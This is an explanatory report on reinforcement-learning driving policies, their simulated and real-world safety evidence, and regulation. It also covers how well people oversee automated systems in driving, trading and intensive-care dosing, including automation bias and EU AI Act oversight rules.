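The most quoted result is that the policy drives for 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents, which are collisions or departures from the road. The 17.5 years are continuous driving time at an average of about 20 km/h, so someone who drives for an hour a day would need 420 years to drive for that long.

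Cusumano-Towner and colleagues measured how rarely the policy fails inside the Gigaflow simulator, under easier conditions than in training. They reduced the random disturbances to the cars' motion, let the policy act more often and set every road user to put safety first. Each car shared the road only with copies of the same policy, and none had to interpret camera images.

The same policy's incident rate depended heavily on the other traffic, and it was far higher in the Waymax scenes. These add up to 98 hours of driving, in which the policy had a collision about every half hour. The five collisions that were both avoidable and its own fault still amount to one about every 20 hours. That isn't a road-safety rate either, because short scenes with faulty simulated drivers are a poor sample of ordinary driving.

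Cusumano-Towner and colleagues put their figure beside two for human drivers.

| Drivers | Events counted | Distance per event |
|---|---|---|
| Gigaflow's policy, among copies of itself | Simulated collisions and departures from the road | over 3,000,000 km |
| US drivers | Crashes reported to the police | 829,000 km |
| Ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco | Crashes, including minor ones | 24,800 km |

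The two human figures differ by a factor of 33. City traffic accounts for some of the gap, and most of the rest comes from counting minor crashes that nobody reports. Anyone who compares a driving policy with "human drivers" has to choose a figure from this range.

### Driving that other people expect

When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both need to know who goes first. A policy trained by self-play learns a convention that works with copies of itself, but the reward doesn't require that convention to match the one people use. *SPACeR* (2025) describes this as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, because a policy that maximises reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate with people. Sisask and colleagues saw a mild case in CARLA. Their policy pulled out to pass a vehicle and met an oncoming car, both cars braked, and neither did anything to resolve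 the standoff.

Cornelisse and colleagues added a small amount of human driving data to self-play, which cut at-fault collisions to about a third and changed how the policy drove. An average episode lasted 3.8 seconds with pure self-play and 6.4 seconds with the human data. The pure self-play policy deviated from the recorded human driver by 13.3 metres along the road and 2.4 metres to the side. Adding human data reduced these errors to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The pure self-play policy mostly took the right route but drove much too fast, as one would expect from a learner that discounts later rewards.

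The collision rate does not count scenes in which the policy left the road. This happened in 1.4% of scenes with 30 minutes of human data, compared with 0.6% for pure self-play, so the share of scenes completed without any failure stayed at about 97%.

The test is also seriously limited because the other road users were recordings. A recorded driver can't brake for the policy or be confused by it, so the test measures how well the policy adapts to people's driving but not how people would respond to it. Cornelisse and colleagues leave open whether the results carry over to real roads.

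More human-like driving is not always safer. In one comparison, the imitation method matched the statistics of human driving more closely than any self-play policy, with a realism score of 0.755 against 0.725 for the policy that used 30 minutes of human data, but it caused more than twice as many collisions.

More self-play alone doesn't solve the problem. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) tested policies among copies of themselves and among cars controlled by a simple car-following rule, after up to 100 billion training steps. The extra training didn't close the performance gap between the two kinds of traffic, and the paper presents Gigaflow's varied reward weights as a better remedy. *DriveZero* (2026) compared self-play with training a single learning car in mixed traffic and found no consistent advantage for self-play, even with twice as many updates. The variety of road users may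 matter more than whether they are also learning.

### Learning from camera images

The policies described so far receive a list of exact positions, which a real car has to work out from its sensors. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* partly addresses this problem in three steps. First, a teacher policy learns by reinforcement learning from exact positions. The teacher then trains a second network, the student, which sees only simple pictures in which cars are boxes and traffic lights are small spheres. Finally, the vision part of the student learns to produce the same internal description from a real photograph as from a simple picture of the same scene, while the planning part stays unchanged.

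In HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator that reconstructs real scenes, the policy's average driving score was 38.5, the best on the benchmark. The same type of network trained by copying human drivers scored 35.7. The policy's collisions were also slower, at an average of 1.95 metres per second instead of 5.27. In the most extreme scenes, where other cars try to cause a collision, the network trained on human driving did better (32.5 against 21.6) because it tended to drive fast and escape, while the more cautious policy gave way and often got stuck.

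The policy's leading score of 38.5 is still far below what a driverless car would need, and the policy completed only half of its route on average. The simulation, which represents objects as boxes, contains no debris, unusual obstacles, bad weather or glare. The teacher can also demonstrate behavior that the student can't learn to copy, such as slowing down for a pedestrian whom the student can't see behind a van.

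*Pictura* (2026) trains a driving policy without a teacher. The policy learns to see and drive at the same time, through self-play from rendered camera views. The images are simplified because photorealistic ones would take too much compute at this scale.

### Practising rare situations

Gigaflow's roads have no construction zones or jaywalkers. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026), which comes mostly from the vehicle software company Applied Intuition, adds both, along with clusters of crashed cars and vehicles parked at the kerb. Its policy, like Gigaflow's, used no human driving data. It scored 94.19 on nuPlan, slightly above Gigaflow, and 70.87 on InterPlan, where the best earlier planner scored 63.66. InterPlan is a set of 80 scenes that adds similar hazards to recorded traffic.

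A routine benchmark can miss large differences in how well a planner handles hazards. With one setting, the earlier planner, SPDM, scored 92.28 on nuPlan, which tests ordinary traffic, and 42.00 on InterPlan, which tests hazards. With another setting, it scored 91.60 and 63.66. A buyer who looked only at nuPlan would have chosen the first setting.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the InterPlan hazards resemble scenes the policy had already practised. The result is therefore good evidence that practice helps with hazards someone has listed, but only weak evidence about other hazards. The policy also still caused collisions in scenes with listed hazards. On a larger set of 335 such scenes, it scored 95.5 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, which implies that it caused a collision in at least one scene in 22.

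A policy trained only on maps of US cities drove about as realistically in Singapore, where traffic keeps left, as one whose training maps included Singapore. It seems to have learned to follow the lanes on the map instead of keeping to a fixed side of the road. But it needs a detailed map and exact positions, and random variation in training doesn't fully make up for physics missing from the simulator, such as tyre friction and suspension. Wu and colleagues, like Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, leave tests on real vehicles to future work.

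### What companies say they use

Companies with vehicles on the road describe reinforcement learning as one of several components in their systems. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that large teacher models learn to drive safely, comfortably and lawfully, and smaller student models learn from them and run in the car. Waymo uses simulation for both training and testing. A separate layer in the car checks every path the learned driver proposes.

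Waymo (2026) mentions reinforcement learning in connection with that checking layer, which compares each path with physical limits and traffic laws. This differs from a classic shield, where a simple component checks a complicated one. If the checker was trained on a reward, someone has to review whether that reward was right, as they would for the driving policy.

PlusAI, which develops self-driving trucks, uses self-play to create simulated traffic for training its driving system, SuperDrive. According to PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), SuperDrive starts from more than 7 million miles of expert human driving, then practices among simulated drivers that learned by self-play. Engineers make this traffic harder, for instance by telling 60% of the drivers to change lanes at the same moment, and SuperDrive learns from the resulting cut-ins and near misses. A separate layer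 called Guardrails checks its proposed paths for collisions before the truck follows one. PlusAI writes that the system's safety is "now moving beyond human capability", but it gives no crash figures and was writing before the commercial launch.

Other truck companies' pages also need careful reading. Kodiak had its system in 20 trucks at the end of 2025 and runs trucks with nobody in the cab. Kodiak's *Training Physical AI at Scale* says that most of its models learn mainly from labels generated by other software, with some human labels to correct mistakes. It warns that errors could grow through "reinforcement" in this loop, but uses the word in its everyday sense, so the passage isn't evidence that the trucks use reinforcement learning. Torc's *Beyond Imitation Learning* describes self-play from camera images, but presents it as research.

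Some of Waymo's rivals use a single network to turn sensor data directly into driving actions. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, argues in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that this adds risk, because even the best models hallucinate and a moving car can't start over after an error. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, since it has already paid for the slower approach.

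### What fleet crash rates measure

Waymo estimates that its driverless fleet has avoided 841 crashes with injuries, the newest crash figure for such a fleet. The estimate starts from police records of human crashes in the places where Waymo operates, then adjusts for the streets its cars use and for unreported injuries. An independent study reported by TechSpot put Waymo's overall crash rate 68% below that of human drivers.

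The size of the benefit depends on the benchmark. Waymo's rate in that study is one crash per 1.26 million km. That would be only 34% lower than the national figure of one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, but 98% lower than the San Francisco ride-hailing figure. Neither comparison would be fair, because the figures cover different events or different roads. A careful comparison matches the city, the type of road and the severity of the crash.

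Even a perfectly matched comparison of crash rates between Waymo and human drivers measures the whole service, not just the driving policy. Waymo's cars have many sensors, detailed maps, a checking layer and remote staff, and the company decides where they drive and when they stop. The human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic brakes. A low crash rate is strong evidence that Waymo's combination works in the places where it operates. It is almost no evidence of whether reinforcement learning made any part of the service safer, or whether another company's policy would be safe without the other parts.

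Isolating the learning method's effect on crashes would take an experiment. A company could give half its cars a planner trained with reinforcement learning and the other half one trained only by imitation, with everything else the same. If one group crashed at Waymo's rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles and the other at half that rate, each group would need to drive about 37 million miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the second group's rate were only 10% lower, each would need more than a billion miles. Smaller companies would have to rely on simulation for this question, so the simulator needs testing.

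### Checks before launch

Scenario tests usually come first because they are cheap and repeatable. Developers run the policy through a catalogue of situations, such as a cut-in at high speed or a child behind a parked car, and vary the speeds and distances. As InterPlan shows, the results are more informative if the policy wasn't trained on the same situations. An assessor can therefore keep part of the catalogue out of training.

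The assessor also needs proof that the simulator is credible. One useful check is to replay recorded human driving in it. When Wu and colleagues did something similar, human drivers registered as off the road several times as often in Boston and Pittsburgh as elsewhere, because the maps of those cities had the road edges in the wrong place. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that as their policy improved, the remaining failures were increasingly caused by bugs, including gaps in the road surface less than a millimetre wide.

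Those bugs made the policy look worse than it was. Errors that make it look safer are more dangerous and harder to notice, because engineers tend to investigate only the runs that end in a crash. To find these errors, engineers can perform the same manoeuvre in the simulator and on a closed track. Suppose the simulated car stops from 50 km/h in 20 metres on a wet road and the real one needs 26. Any simulated stop under those conditions that ends less than 6 metres from an obstacle could then be a collision in reality.

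Closed-track tests use real tyres and sensors, but only staged hazards. Testing on public roads adds unstaged hazards, at first with a safety driver on board. Policies can still fail in the move from simulator to street. Sisask and colleagues' policy, for example, failed to stop at many stop signs, probably because their map of Tartu stored stop and yield signs as the same kind of line, so they never penalised crossing one. There was nobody to yield to in 62% of the violations they reviewed, but the car created a dangerous situation in 14%.

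### Incident reports, recalls and updates

After launch, regulators learn about problems mainly from reports. In the United States, a 2021 federal order requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving, and a 2025 amendment set a five-day deadline for serious ones. Crash reports omit dangerous behaviour that doesn't lead to a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus when no child is crossing.

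Companies can fix recalled driving software remotely. In May 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 1,200 cars because some had hit gates and chains across the road. It had already sent the fleet a corrected version. In December 2025 it announced another recall because cars had passed stopped school buses. Updating software remotely is faster than replacing brakes one car at a time, but a faulty update can also reach every car within days.

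Retraining a network to fix one fault can create others. For example, the old version might fail 20 of 10,000 test scenes and the new one 15, including ten that the old version handled correctly. If those ten all involve cyclists, the update has made the cars more dangerous for cyclists. Finding this requires comparing the versions scene by scene, because the total number of failures fell. After that comparison, a sensible company would release the update to a few cars first.

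### What the rules demand

Governments differ mainly in how much evidence they want before the first passenger gets in.

| Rules | Evidence before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| UN draft regulation | An audit of how the maker manages safety, a safety case, and tests on tracks and roads | Monitoring and incident reports |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Much the same, with proof that any simulator used is credible | Incident reports to the approval authority |
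| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Evidence that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Investigation, with power to suspend or withdraw authorisation |
| US federal rules | The maker's own certification that the vehicle meets equipment standards | Crash reports, investigations and recalls |

The UN already had a regulation for automated lane keeping, in which a car stays in its lane on a motorway while a person remains ready to take over. In January 2026 a UN working group approved a much broader draft for automated driving and sent it on for a June vote. UN vehicle rules take effect through the countries that apply them, and the United States isn't part of the agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals.

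Britain's act requires authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is stricter than the human average that fleet studies use, and harder to measure because police records don't group drivers by competence. The government planned to bring the act fully into force in the second half of 2027, with permits for pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

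No US federal agency approves driving software before launch, but states can require permits. California issues them first for testing with a safety driver, then for testing without one, and finally for commercial service. It can also withdraw permission for one kind of road, as it did when it took Waymo off freeways.

The EU rules come closest to setting a numerical safety limit. They give an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though makers may use other measures. By the rule of three, showing through driving alone that a system meets this limit would take 30 million hours without a death. At an average of 30 mph, that is 900 million miles, more than three times the distance Waymo's driverless cars had covered by September 2026. As adopted in 2022, the regulation also limited approvals to 1,500 cars of each type a year. A fleet of that size, with each car driving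 50,000 miles a year, would need 12 years to drive that far, so approval has to depend mostly on simulation, track tests and the maker's safety argument.

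## What human oversight can catch

Approval tests can't find every fault in a learned policy, so hospitals, trading firms and car companies also rely on people to stop bad decisions while the system is running. A person can do this only if they have enough time to act and the authority to overrule the system. They must also be able to recognise the error, and either know something the system doesn't or make better use of the same information.

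| | Doctor confirming a daily insulin dose | Trader watching an algorithm | Remote assistant to a driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Minutes or hours | Far too little for one order, perhaps enough for a running total | Enough if the car has stopped, none just before a crash |
| Extra information | The patient has stopped eating | News that explains a price move | What a police officer's gesture means |
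| Errors that stand out | A dose ten times too large | Sales far above the plan | A car waiting behind a parked van |
| Errors that don't | A dose two units too large | Collusion between algorithms | A hazard outside the camera's view |
| Authority | Can refuse any dose | Can stop the algorithm but not undo its trades | Can answer the car's questions, but may not control it |

The doctor is in by far the best position to catch errors, but even a careful doctor can't see a small error that affects every patient. If a sepsis policy raised the death rate from 20% to 21%, nobody would notice at the bedside, and a trial would need about 25,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

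### Runaway orders and stranded cars

In late July 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital began installing new software on its eight order-routing servers, but it missed one of them. On 1 August, old code on that server helped send more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes, or about 1,500 a second. According to the SEC, 97 automated emails had mentioned an error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff trying to fix the problem made it worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Knight lost more than $460 million.

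Knight's staff had the authority to intervene and some time to do it, but they didn't understand what was going wrong. A learned policy would probably be harder to diagnose than Knight's software, which followed fixed rules, because there may be no faulty line of code to find.

Human intervention worked better in the 2022 crash in Nordic share prices, although a human mistake had also started it. A Citigroup trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, hard blocks automatically stopped $255 billion of it. A pop-up window also listed 711 warnings, but it relied on the trader to read them, and the trader dismissed it with only the first 18 visible. The remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order.

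Remote assistance for driverless cars usually begins when the car requests help. Waymo's remote staff can look through a car's cameras and answer a question, such as whether a road is closed, but the software keeps control of the driving and can disregard the answer. This works when the car can safely wait, but is little use in an emergency. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. This happened within seconds, too quickly for a remote worker to understand the scene and step in.

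Remote help can also run short just when many cars need it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights, but some first asked staff to confirm it was safe. Waymo said the surge of requests caused delays, which added to the congestion. A company that staffs its control room for an average day will have too few people for such a surge.

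### Doctors faced with dangerous advice

The most direct evidence on doctors comes from *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), a study in a simulated intensive-care ward at Imperial College London. It tested 38 doctors, each with six imaginary sepsis patients. The ward had a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

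For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour and then saw a recommendation on a screen. The doctor could then change the doses, ask for a second opinion and say whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation. The researchers had written all six recommendations themselves. Four were safe and two were unsafe, meaning extreme over- or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a large increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves.

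| | Unsafe advice (76 cases) | Safe advice (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor would stop it or ask for a second opinion | 92% | not given |

Doctors would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through, or about six if every request for a second opinion had led to a refusal. The study's summary says that doctors "rejected" 92%, but that figure counts requests for a second opinion as rejections. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%, so a hospital that gives such a program to junior staff at night needs to have a senior colleague available.

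Human overseers can also give in to pressure. Each doctor had one unsafe case in which the nurse made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, switched from stopping the dangerous dose to accepting it.

The doctors' refusals of safe advice matter more when errors are rare. In the experiment, a third of the advice was unsafe, and about 41% of the refusals were of safe advice. If only one recommendation in 100 were unsafe and doctors behaved the same way, that share would rise to about 97%. Refusing safe advice needn't hurt the patient, since the doctor gives another dose instead, but it removes much of the benefit of a good policy.

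Several features of the experiment probably made the doctors look better than they would on a real ward. The unsafe doses were extreme, the doctors had no time pressure, and they knew that nobody had yet tested the system on current patients. They also chose their own doses before seeing the recommendation.

### What the doctors looked at

Explanations are a common safeguard against bad advice, because a doctor who sees the program's reasons might spot a mistake in them. The simulated ward study tested this by showing four explanations beside each recommendation: the program's estimate of how much better its dose was than the alternatives, the predicted effect on the risk of death, the five most influential facts about the patient, and three similar examples from the training data.

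A companion paper, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), reports where 19 of the doctors looked. Their eyes settled on the screen with the advice an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones. Most of the difference came from looking at the recommended dose. Their eyes settled on each explanation an average of 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones. That difference was not statistically significant, though 19 doctors were too few to rule out a real one. The doctors also did not look more at the chart or the monitor after unsafe advice. They seem to have recognised a bad dose by comparing it with what they already had in mind, without investigating why the program had suggested it.

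The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but how highly they rated an individual explanation had no clear link to how much they looked at it. This is a concern for rules that rely on explanations, such as the US exemption for software whose reasoning a professional can review, because a doctor who can review the reasoning may still not do so.

### How deference builds up

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer and fail to look for or notice evidence against it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which clinicians deferred more to an AI suggestion when they saw it before forming their own judgement. Doctors are therefore more likely to defer to a program that fills in tomorrow's dose and waits for a click than to one that first asks them to enter a dose.

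Training doctors to evaluate AI output critically may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult answers from ChatGPT-4o, now an old model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six answers. Those doctors scored 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

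The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it isn't clear that the doctors with flawed answers did worse than they would have done alone. They may have done worse than the other doctors partly because they missed out on three good answers. The trial also concerned diagnosis by a language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a dosing policy.

A doctor who follows a program's advice changes the evidence that could reveal misplaced trust in it. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, told doctors that an AI had labelled 60 imaginary patients as either highly or only slightly sensitive to a new drug. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label. The doctors saw each result immediately, yet they generally kept trusting the labels. In a second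 experiment, the drug had no effect, and the doctors failed to notice that either.

An invented example shows how the labels could seem right. Suppose 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recover, whatever their label. If a doctor treats 80% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 50% of the others, 60% of the first group recover (0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20%) but only 45% of the second. The difference comes entirely from the doctor's choices. A doctor could avoid the mistake by comparing treated patients in one group with treated patients in the other, but that is hard to do from memory. The doctors also saw only the label, the treatment and the result, whereas on a ward they could examine the patient.

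Some doctors tend to distrust a program instead. For *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-linsell and colleagues interviewed nine intensive-care doctors and nurses in London, who preferred suggestions that matched their own views. That preference protects patients from strange errors, but it also makes clinicians less likely to follow a policy that has found a better treatment than the usual one.

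### Why 98.9% acceptance proves little

In the randomised insulin trial in Shanghai, doctors reviewed the program's doses on their morning rounds and adopted 752 of 760, or 98.9%. At least three very different situations could have produced that figure. The numbers of bad doses in the table are invented.

| Situation | Bad doses | Bad doses refused | Good doses refused | Bad doses given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
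| Good program, careful doctors | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Worse program, inattentive doctors | 40 | 8 | 0 | 32 |
| Faultless program, slightly fussy doctors | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

No patient in the trial had severe hypoglycaemia, so a large number of grossly dangerous doses is unlikely, but there could have been dozens of slightly wrong ones. Ten doctors who used the program rated it 4.4 out of 5 for safety and 4.2 for saving time. These ratings are also consistent with all three situations, because checking less carefully saves time too.

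The way the program learned also makes high acceptance unsurprising. Chen and colleagues trained it to predict the doses in hospital records, and in testing its predictions differed from the recorded doses by about 7% on average. Doctors have little reason to refuse recommendations this close to what they already prescribe. A reinforcement learning policy is trained to choose doses that lead to better outcomes, so it may depart further from doctors' usual practice. Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations from Wang and colleagues' system, which does use reinforcement learning, though differences in the trials and patients could also explain the lower figure.

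If the Shanghai doctors had refused safe advice as often as the doctors in the Imperial simulation, they would have refused about 220 of the 760 doses even if every one had been safe. But doctors disagree much more about sepsis than about the next day's insulin dose, and refusing advice has no consequences in a simulation, so neither acceptance rate can be used to estimate the other.

### Planted errors and logged overrides

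A hospital could measure how well doctors check recommendations by planting errors, as airports do when they insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of luggage. It could add an imaginary patient to the morning list with a recommended dose ten times too high, or change the recommendation for a real patient and have the software block the dose if the doctor accepts it. The second method is more realistic but needs an extremely reliable block and approval from an ethics board.

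Suppose the hospital plants 50 errors and the doctors catch 40. If they also catch eight real errors in the same period, there were probably about ten real errors, and the doctors missed about two. This estimate assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones. A tenfold overdose is much easier to spot than a dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys, so the planted errors should include some of both.

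Logs can show the same thing without deceiving anyone. For a random tenth of patients, the software could ask for the doctor's own dose before showing its recommendation. A doctor who chooses 14 units, sees a recommendation of 20 and accepts it without giving a reason may be deferring to the software. If this happens often and the patients do no better on the software's doses, the checking is weak. The log should also contain the reason for every refusal and what happened to the patient. Ying and colleagues recorded when doctors departed from the recommended dose, but their article gives only the total, which was eight refusals against 752 acceptances. The reasons for the refusals would be better evidence of how doctors check the doses than the number of acceptances is.

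### When failures become rare

People get worse at finding things that seldom appear. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searching for tools in pictures of cluttered bags missed 7% of the tools when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when one bag in 100 did. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), radiologists missed 12% of breast cancers when half of the cases had cancer, and 30% when cancer was about as rare as in ordinary screening.

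A more robust policy fails less often, so the same effect could make its overseers less alert. Whether patients or passengers end up worse off depends on how much the failure rate falls compared with any rise in the share of failures that overseers miss.

| | Errors per 1,000 decisions | Share that people miss | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Slightly more robust | 5 | 30% | 1.5 |
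| Much more robust | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

In this invented example, the small improvement increases harm, while the large one reduces it. People miss a tenth of the original policy's errors, so a policy that made a tenth as many errors would do no more harm than before even if nobody checked it. Modest gains in robustness are therefore more worrying than large ones, especially if a company cites them as a reason to cut staff. In the bag experiment, the volunteers became much worse at finding tools, but the total number they missed still fell from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 bags.

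Task design can reduce the problem. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, found that the effect largely disappeared when people could correct their previous answer, which suggests that many misses were hasty responses. A hospital could similarly leave a few minutes between a doctor's approval and the order going to the nurse, so that the doctor can correct a mistake. Planted errors may also help, because they make errors less rare. However, none of these experiments tested people supervising a learned policy, and a doctor who also has to treat the patient may stay more alert than someone looking at pictures for an hour.

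Human oversight of a self-driving car can fail because the safety driver stops paying attention. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. US accident investigators found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. The driver's only job was to intervene when needed, with the information and authority to brake. The crash shows that having a person in the driver's seat is weak evidence of supervision, though a single crash can't show that better software makes drivers less attentive.

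### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. Under the article, they should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

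These duties match the conditions for effective oversight fairly well, but Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A maker could provide a stop button and a warning about automation bias without measuring whether anyone uses the button at the right moment.

The Act reaches the three sectors to very different degrees.

| Sector | Does Article 14 apply? | From when |
|---|---|---|
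| Healthcare | Yes, to AI medical devices that need an outside assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Driving | Not directly, because vehicle law is to adopt similar requirements | No date yet |
| Finance | Not to trading, but it does apply to scoring people's credit and pricing their life or health insurance | 2 December 2027 |

The dates come from amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Cooley says the delay was mainly because technical standards weren't ready. The original dates were 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and 2 August 2026 for uses the Act lists separately, such as credit scoring. A device on the market before its deadline can stay on sale without meeting the new duties as long as its design doesn't change significantly. An insulin program launched in early 2028 could therefore be exempt from Article 14 for years, unless retraining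 counts as a significant change.

For cars, the AI Act leaves most requirements to product-specific laws. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, says that those laws will adopt matching requirements "in due course". Financial rules already require trading firms to monitor their algorithms in real time, so the gap in the Act matters less in trading than it might seem.

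The same amendments softened a general duty on training. Organisations that make or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, and now have to take measures to support their learning. Article 14 may also stop applying directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out changes to medical-device law and to the AI Act's list of product laws. If medical devices moved to the part of the list that contains cars, the duty to make an insulin program open to effective oversight would depend on medical-device law.
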